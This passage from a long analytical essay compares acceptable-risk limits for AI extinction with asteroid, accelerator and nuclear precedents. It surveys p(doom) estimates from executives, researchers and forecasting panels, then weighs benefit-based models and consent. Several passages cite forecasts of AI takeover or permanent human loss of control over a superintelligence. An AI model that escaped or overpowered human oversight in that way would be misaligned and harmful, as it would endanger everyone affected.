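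Kent objected that two in 100 million is not a small risk when everyone could die. With the 6 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths is 120. He thought nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If people dislike gambling with large losses, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, so a risk of two in 100 million would be unacceptable too. The Brookhaven group's weakest upper limit on the risk corresponded to 60,000 expected deaths.

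The head of the CERN panel told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. According to Kent, the bound sounds so reassuring because people hear it as a risk to themselves. Two in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark.

The Brookhaven group had described some of its figures, including an early upper limit of about one in 10,000, as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew such language and stopped judging what level of risk would be acceptable. It still held that the theoretical arguments were enough to rule out the catastrophe, and Kent didn't dispute this. His numbers are upper limits on the risk, which may well have been zero.

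The same calculation for Russell's limit is short:

8,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 80 expected deaths per year

Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year allows five times as much risk as the CERN bound that Kent rejected. That bound covered ten years, so it comes to one in 500 million per year. Over ten years, Russell's limit would mean 800 expected deaths.

Eighty deaths a year would be scandalous for a physics experiment but an excellent record for a worldwide industry, since road traffic kills more than a million people a year. Kent accepts that benefits can justify a risk, but insists that they can't make it negligible. How far the benefits of AI can justify its risks is a large, separate question. But counting expected deaths leaves out much of what makes extinction bad, including the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

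Kent calculates two stricter limits. As he reads British radiation policy, it did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger than five, so he divides the limit by a billion and gets 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future people count as much as present ones, and humanity could keep its current size for another billion years, extinction would take 10 million times more lives, and the limit drops to 10⁻²². He admits that critics may call such limits Utopian. He offers them mainly to start a debate, because he thinks nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

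The table compares the limits these lines of reasoning produce. The last column gives the risk factor for an extinction risk of 10 per cent over ten years, or 1.05 per cent per year.

| Basis for the limit | Limit per year | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks together (Ord's guess) | 1 in a million | 10,500 |
| Russell's limit, or a 10 km asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 1 million |
| The "asteroid test" | 1 in a billion | 10 million |
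| One expected death per year | 1 in 8 billion | 84 million |
| British level for 100 deaths, scaled in proportion | 1 in 8 trillion | 84 billion |
| Kent's limit from radiation policy | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 10 trillion |

Most of these limits are stricter than Russell's, and some are far stricter. How regulators treat accidents that kill many people therefore gives little support to the objection that one in 100 million is absurdly demanding. A critic can instead cite the natural background risk as a whole or the benefits of AI.

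### Compton's three in a million

A precedent for the looser end of the scale comes from the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Before the test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly below that.

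If this is true, Compton accepted a one-off risk 300 times as large as the annual risk Russell would allow. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, Kent's method gives roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing the risk against the possibility of losing a world war.

The calculation Compton is supposed to have relied on probably never existed. Kent checked the Los Alamos study of atmospheric ignition and found physical arguments that the reaction could not sustain itself and a recommendation for further work, but no probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original analysis, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

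Kent nevertheless believes that Compton said it, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that portrayed him as willing to gamble with the whole of humanity. Three in a million may therefore be a fair record of the risk that one physicist thought he could justify in wartime, though it is poor evidence of how dangerous the test was. People still bring up the episode in arguments about AI. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report on extreme AI risks in which the think tank Strategic Foresight Group retells it and asks whether society should tolerate any risk to the survival of civilisation; if the answer is no, the limit is zero and Russell's division is impossible.

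## Where the estimates of AI risk come from

Russell divides an estimate of AI risk by a limit of one in 100 million. The limit is based on counts of things such as craters and reactor accidents, while the estimate is based on asking people how likely doom is. AI researchers call the answer p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they disagree on whether doom means that everyone dies, that people permanently lose control of AI, or that something else goes terribly wrong. Many of the best-known figures also don't specify a time period.

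### What company leaders have said

The 25 per cent figure that Russell repeatedly cites comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025). His answer was vaguer than the question, and he gave no time period.

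Amodei's meaning is clearer from a 2023 podcast, where he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage, in which he combines the danger of models going wrong by themselves with the danger of people, organisations or states doing harm. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might count, even if nearly everyone survived. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises his January 2026 essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage", which fits this broad reading.

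Other people have since made Amodei's claim more definite than he did. Russell called it a risk of extinction on the podcast. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, gives Amodei's figure as a 25 per cent chance of human extinction "within the next few decades". It links to the Axios story, but in his answer there Amodei mentions neither extinction nor decades.

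The attribution to Daron Acemoglu in Russell's sworn testimony looks like a slip for Dario Amodei, either by Russell or by whoever transcribed him.

Elon Musk is the other company head with a figure on record. Axios gave it as up to 20 per cent. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports it as a 10 to 20 per cent chance of "killer robots murdering us all", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 30 per cent. Sundar Pichai of Google told a podcast in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but Axios quotes no number from him. Russell therefore has sources for a range of about 10 to 25 per cent among chief executives, though the most careful statement behind that range is not about extinction.

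The 50 per cent at the top of Russell's New Delhi range has no source among the heads of leading AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 50 per cent from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist turned AI policy researcher; over 80 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; over 95 from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; and 99.9 from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI comes closest to being a chief executive with a 50 per cent estimate.

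The list presents its figures as estimates of extinction, but the 46 per cent it gives for Paul Christiano is his estimate for any irreversible ruin. His estimate for most people dying is 20 per cent. The list puts Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, but in 2024 he said more than 50, so his estimates alone cover both ends of Russell's range.

### The resignation at Anthropic

Seven months after Russell's talk, people inside the companies began to give figures that were easier to use. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not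 call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems' goals match people's) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

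Hubinger gave only a personal estimate, but he specified both an event and a period, which few others have done. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He was more guarded about deaths, writing that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die".

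Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, has used the same figure for two different events. In a Guardian essay on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a time frame in that passage. At a summit on 23 October, he gave one in three as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. A takeover could conceivably leave people alive, so the second figure ought to be lower unless he thinks a takeover almost always means death. EconoTimes reports that Turner called the estimate an intuitive judgement and said that the outcome "depends on what we do next".

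| Who | When | Probability | Of what | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, misuse included | not stated |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | not stated |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Turner | September 2026 | about 1 in 3 | AI takeover | not stated |
| Turner | October 2026 | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity | 10 years |

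### Surveys of researchers

People who volunteer a p(doom) in public are unlikely to be typical. AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to avoid this problem by writing to large numbers of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers answered that year's survey in October.

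Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. In the most quoted version, they asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent. Depending on the version of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

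An estimate of one in ten was common among researchers even in 2023, though not typical. But the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, and this version has no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version limited to the next 100 years, close to the mean without a limit. Either most of the researchers who worry expect the danger within a century, or people pay little attention to the period when they answer such questions.

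The estimates depend more on who answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the mean before the event was 50.5 per cent, with the median between 40 and 60. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who come to an evening about AI risk tend to be worried already, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI. The people who raised their hands in New Delhi were part of the same sort of audience.

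Selection may work the other way among researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The low estimates may come from people who don't know the arguments for AI risk, though a sceptic can reply that people who already find those arguments convincing are more likely to study them.

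In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a newer survey, asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to become catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changes. They judged that five would stay above 10 per cent with realistic countermeasures.

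IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that "catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused losses that large but killed nobody would qualify. The article also notes that a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks. The study therefore supports Russell's general complaint, but its figures are unsuitable for his ratio.

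### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They made forecasts, read one another's reasons and revised their estimates. The institute offered incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the four stages. The AI experts' final median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 per cent, still about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the figure used earlier to calculate the lowest risk factor.

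The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds, which is sensible because nobody can check the forecast itself until 2100.

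The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public every few weeks or months. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. LEAP also asked the experts to imagine slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. In September the institute also began collecting forecasts from four leading AI models.

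| Who forecast | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | – | – | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | – | – | about 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% | 5% | 10% |
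| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Extinction is a far more extreme outcome than losing a tenth of humanity, so the panel's estimates for it would have to be lower than these. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent within a decade" is therefore far above the median panel expert's estimate, even under rapid progress. Users of the prediction site Metaculus are closer to the panel. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, and attributed about three of those five percentage points to AI.

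The AI models also gave an estimate of 0.01 per cent for the next 12 months. This is 10,000 times Russell's limit, but it covers the wider event of a catastrophe, not only extinction. If only one such catastrophe in a hundred killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 100 times his limit. The estimate is hardly independent of the human ones above, since the models learned from text that includes them all, but it is one of the few already expressed as a risk per year.

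### How the forecasters have scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction by 2100, but Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

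AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class (famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize). The LEAP experts expected faster progress. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

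Todd sat on the panel, so he is not a neutral judge, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow. He also says most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

The company leaders' success in predicting what their own products would do, which they can see before anyone else, doesn't show that they are right about whether a more capable system would kill people. The record on employment also suggests that big gains in ability needn't bring equally quick effects on the world. Still, the scores do undermine the lowest estimates. The panel's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does. A forecaster who shares that view and has underestimated the pace of progress should move towards the estimate in the rapid row of the table. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their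 AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' most common choice for AI's importance rose from "technology of the decade" (38 per cent of them) to "technology of the century" (43 per cent).

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the use of these estimates to guide policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to set priorities among speculative dangers. Governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, for instance, and a probability estimate alone is not a reason to give AI a higher priority.

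The objection is serious because only one half of Russell's ratio can be checked against data. Anyone who doubts the asteroid rate can recount the craters, but Turner's one in three is his own judgement. AI has never wiped out a species, so there is no frequency to count, and there is no accepted theory for working out how often a superintelligence would turn on people. *The Economics of p(doom)* tries to build the probability up from four component probabilities, but nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate the components. Good forecasters earn trust by being right about many similar events, which is impossible with human extinction because it can happen only once. Asking for a percentage adds another difficulty, because a person who thinks AI meets Russell's limit would have to write about 0.00008 per cent for the period to 2100, and few people think in such figures.

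The risk could be higher or lower than the estimates, so a figure of 10 per cent should not be treated as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss the danger either. In an essay that followed Hubinger's post, they argued that alignment alone cannot make AI safe, but did not address his figure, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They want human oversight and isolation of AI systems, AI tools that defend against attacks, and plans for recovery. If those measures work, the probability depends on them as well as on AI itself, which a single p(doom) does not show.

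Sebastian Benthall, who builds models of large social systems, objects to the event rather than the number. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it could destroy, and the vulnerability is how badly it would damage it. He finds the exposure clear enough if it is every human life, but thinks "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. If somebody uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and virologists are better placed to judge it than AI researchers. If such a virus is possible, people might have made it a little later without AI, in which case public health deserves at least as much alarm as AI does.

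A probability can still make sense when it covers several routes. The chance of dying on the road includes drunk drivers, ice and brake failure, and we can know that roads are dangerous without separating them. But the objection matters for Russell's ratio, because a regulator who enforces a limit on AI has to decide which deaths AI caused. AI adds much less risk if it only brings a man-made plague forward by a year than if it makes possible something that people could never have done without it. Benthall suspects that the second possibility is what people really fear, and he wants evidence for it from people who study how societies survive attack.

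Whether people agree about AI risk also depends on which hazard they mean. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is sceptical about extinction because he thinks an AI powerful enough to end humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. He does fear people who use AI to kill other people. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent includes harm done by people and states, so Franzen could accept it without changing his mind. His reason for not fearing extinction is less convincing than his fear of misuse, because plenty of intelligent people have not valued the lives of others and he gives no reason to expect better of machines.

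The mathematician Timothy Gowers has replied to dismissals of this kind without defending any particular figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), he explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He describes the debate as having layers, starting with first objections, then standard answers to them, then replies to those answers. He puts his own old argument, that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone, in the first layer, and he thinks sceptics who stop there have not finished working through the debate.

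Gowers also passes on a calculation that doesn't depend on the level of the risk. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the cut was from 30 per cent to 29.9 or from 1 per cent to 0.9. Two people who disagree about p(doom) can therefore agree that the work is worth doing. But the same calculation would justify spending on defence against aliens if somebody asserted that the spending would cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 points. The case for treating AI differently has to come from the arguments about how it might go wrong, and Gowers concentrates on those.

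### Suspicion of commercial motives

Axios reports that Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for "fear marketing". Saying that a product might end the world can attract investors because it implies that the product is very powerful. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) argues that apocalyptic talk feeds a cycle of hype and serves the industry's need for capital. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the apocalyptic account a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

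Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. He also left the industry, which makes a profit motive less likely. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan is also unlikely to have been advertising. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave his estimate of 5 to 50 per cent in 2011, long before there were chatbots to promote.

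These replies are better evidence that the speakers are sincere than that their estimates are accurate. People who spend their careers on a technology may honestly overrate its importance, and colleagues who talk mostly to one another may gradually settle on the same number.

### Whether the builders' own figures are enough

Russell can grant most of this, since he has himself called the 25 per cent a guess. He argues that when the people who build a technology put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, they should have to prove it is safe, rather than others having to prove it is dangerous. Medicines are regulated this way. If the head of a drug company said that a new pill had a one in four chance of killing the patient, the regulator would not need to confirm that figure before acting.

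Used this way, the argument holds even when people disagree widely about the size of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known sceptic, with a p(doom) below 0.01 per cent. Spread over a century, 0.01 per cent is one in a million per year, which is still 100 times Russell's limit. LeCun's estimate is below that figure, so it may well meet the limit. But a company that relied on it would have to show how far below 0.01 per cent the risk is and why, which is the proof Russell wants.

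The comparison with a pill is weaker in one respect, because a drug company describes the risk of its own product, while Amodei's figure covers everyone's AI and whatever governments do with it. He could consistently believe that Anthropic reduces the total risk. His admission therefore supports a rule for the whole industry, which is what Russell asks governments for, but it doesn't show that any one company's next system is too dangerous to release.

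The burden of proof would have to depend on what an AI system can do. If it depended on what chief executives say about the risk, they would have a reason to say nothing. Amodei has given a numerical estimate and Pichai has avoided giving one, but that doesn't justify a lighter burden for Google.

A guess also cannot shift the burden of proof by itself, or anyone could halt a technology by naming a frightening percentage. The builders' figures deserve attention because people with much lower estimates, and nothing to sell, still put the risk far above Russell's limit. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took part because they doubted the danger, yet their estimate of 0.12 per cent by 2100 works out at roughly 1,600 times his limit, though it covers existential catastrophe and not extinction alone. Quoting them instead of Amodei would give Russell a much smaller factor but make his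 demand for proof harder to dismiss.

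## Whether benefits should change the acceptable risk

Russell's limit of one in 100 million stays the same however much people might gain from AI. Many other decisions about risk take the benefits into account. Doctors give cancer patients drugs that nobody would approve for a headache, and medicine is one of the industries Russell holds up as a model for AI. On this view, the acceptable risk rises with the benefit, so nobody can set it without first estimating what people stand to gain.

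The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both quantified this idea. Most of their limits on acceptable extinction risk are between 2 and 97 per cent, millions of times higher than Russell's.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes living standards grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 2. The price is a single gamble on the day society switches the AI on: with probability δ, everyone dies at once. If *U* is the total well-being that people can expect from the future, the gamble is worth taking when

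(1 − δ) × *U*(with AI) > *U*(without AI)

and the highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI) ÷ *U*(with AI)

To calculate *U*, Jones has to decide what life is worth compared with money. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If being dead scores 0, a year at today's living standards scores 6. He also gives each year 2 per cent less weight than the one before, because people care less about the distant future and may not live to see it.

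The result depends on how much people who are already rich gain from more money. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. A constant score of 6 is worth 6 ÷ 0.02 = 300 over the whole future. Growth of 2 per cent a year adds 50 to that and growth of 10 per cent adds 250, so the totals are 350 and 550:

δ* = 1 − 350 ÷ 550 = 36 per cent

Jones reports 35 per cent because he uses a curve slightly more cautious than the logarithm.

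With stronger risk aversion, each doubling of income adds only half as much as the last. (Economists call this γ = 2, while γ = 1 is the logarithmic case.) The yearly score can then never exceed 7, however rich people become. A constant 7 would be worth 350. People fall short of that by 25 if the economy grows at 2 per cent and by 8.3 if it grows at 10 per cent, which leaves 325 and 341.7:

δ* = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9 per cent

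The limit drops from about a third to about a twentieth because wealth can only raise the yearly score from 6 towards 7, while extinction takes it from 6 to 0. Jones's figures for the highest acceptable risk are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
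| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

By these limits, an extinction risk of 10 per cent has a risk factor of about 2, rather than 10 million, if γ is 2. AI would still be too dangerous, but a few years of successful safety research might change that. With nearly logarithmic utility, the risk factor is 0.3 and society should go ahead.

Jones acknowledges that growth of 10 per cent a year for ever is a generous assumption. If AI only raised growth from 2 per cent to 4, the same formulas would give limits of 12.5 per cent with logarithmic utility and 2.5 per cent with γ = 2.

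Jones also considers an extinction risk that recurs every year the AI runs. Because a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a yearly risk of 1 per cent is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent that growth adds. With logarithmic utility, society should then keep running the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer and the cumulative risk has reached a third. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

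The last column of the table shows the limits if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The limit for γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way, and they offset the years that extinction would take. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical gains than on wealth.

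### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his whole argument on longer lives. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell used in his interview that week, and cites earlier remarks by Russell as an example. A roulette player can be safe by putting the gun down, but Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery and will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

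In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with an extinction risk *x* increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. Even if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and over nine years when it is 50 per cent. He finds that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace, since fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. He advises moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready and then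 pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers will learn most when they can test the real system.

All of this counts only people alive now. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought its implications worth exploring. One commenter objected that the view treats extinction as no worse than everyone dying separately, and that people alive now do care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That may be true, but a government can give those people little weight and still care whether humanity survives.

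### If future generations count

If humanity could last another million years, postponing superintelligence by ten years would use up one part in 100,000 of that time. Lowering the extinction risk by even one percentage point would be worth a thousand times that much time. Bostrom himself made this argument in 2003, and he notes in the new paper that very long delays can be best if they lower the risk.

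In Jones's model, too, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when he gives future years almost full weight and leaves out gains in life expectancy, even if AI brings infinite wealth. With γ = 2, his formula gives Russell's limit of one in 100 million if each year counts for about one part in 700 million less than the year before. So someone who weighs benefits against risks can reach a limit as strict as Russell's, but only by caring about people hundreds of millions of years from now almost as much as about people today.

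Longer lives reverse this result. Jones finds that a risk of up to 91 per cent is acceptable if AI halves the death rate and future welfare is barely discounted. He assumes that birth rates stay the same, so longer lives speed up population growth and add enormous numbers of future people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of 50 per cent. Both results compare AI now with no AI ever. If a safer AI could provide the same long lives a few decades later, most of the reason for taking such a risk would disappear.

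### Consent

A heart patient can choose whether to have an operation, but the operation in Bostrom's analogy would have 8 billion patients, most of whom have never heard of the AI developers who would perform it. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the AI companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

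Häggström admits that medical consent doesn't transfer easily to a whole society. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto some people will bear risks they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, calls for consent from a solid majority of the world's population and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this.

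In a classic 1969 study, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology that is twice as useful. His work therefore supports both those who would allow more risk for larger benefits and those who would allow less when people haven't consented.

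Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and did not reproduce his exact numbers. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, not the third. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, but only three usable data points were left after they removed natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 separated them. Starr had also used miners' wages as evidence for the third power, but the relationship became almost linear when Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic pay that miners would earn without any danger.

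Their more basic objection was that accident statistics record the risks people ran, though people may have misjudged those risks or had no alternative. Even if nobody has managed to reduce a death rate, people may never have agreed to it.

Psychologists avoided this problem by asking people directly. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a 1978 experiment in which people judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. As in the original, how much dread a risk inspired and how unfamiliar it was explained much of the variation in judgments. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and it depended more on whether people could choose or control the risk. The sample was small (83 people recruited online), but the result supports Starr's general idea, though not his factor of 1,000.

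The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for the sake of AI's benefits, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". If one person would accept that risk voluntarily, dividing it by 1,000 for people who had no choice gives one in 50,000, which is still 2,000 times Russell's limit. An informed electorate might also vote for a limit of 2 per cent. The argument from consent is a strong objection to companies setting the limit themselves, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

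Häggström also points out that a limit like Aaronson's can't apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

### Who gains, and what people can undo

Both Jones and Bostrom find that the acceptable risk varies from person to person. Poor people gain more from growth, and old or sick people have less to lose by launching early. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of about 10 per cent, twice the average American's limit. Bostrom concludes that a policy that prioritises the worst off should move faster. This makes a fixed limit harder to defend, because dying people can't wait as long as comfortable people can.

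But the people deciding when to launch are not the poor or sick, and they stand to gain money and fame that the rest of the world won't share. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but also found that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger risks. Making AI safer might then encourage them to launch sooner instead of reducing the total risk. A practical advantage of a fixed limit is that a developer can't loosen it by promising larger benefits.

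Extinction also can't be undone, whereas a society that delays AI can still launch it later. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. He also says it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

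### Ten per cent now, or one per cent in ten years

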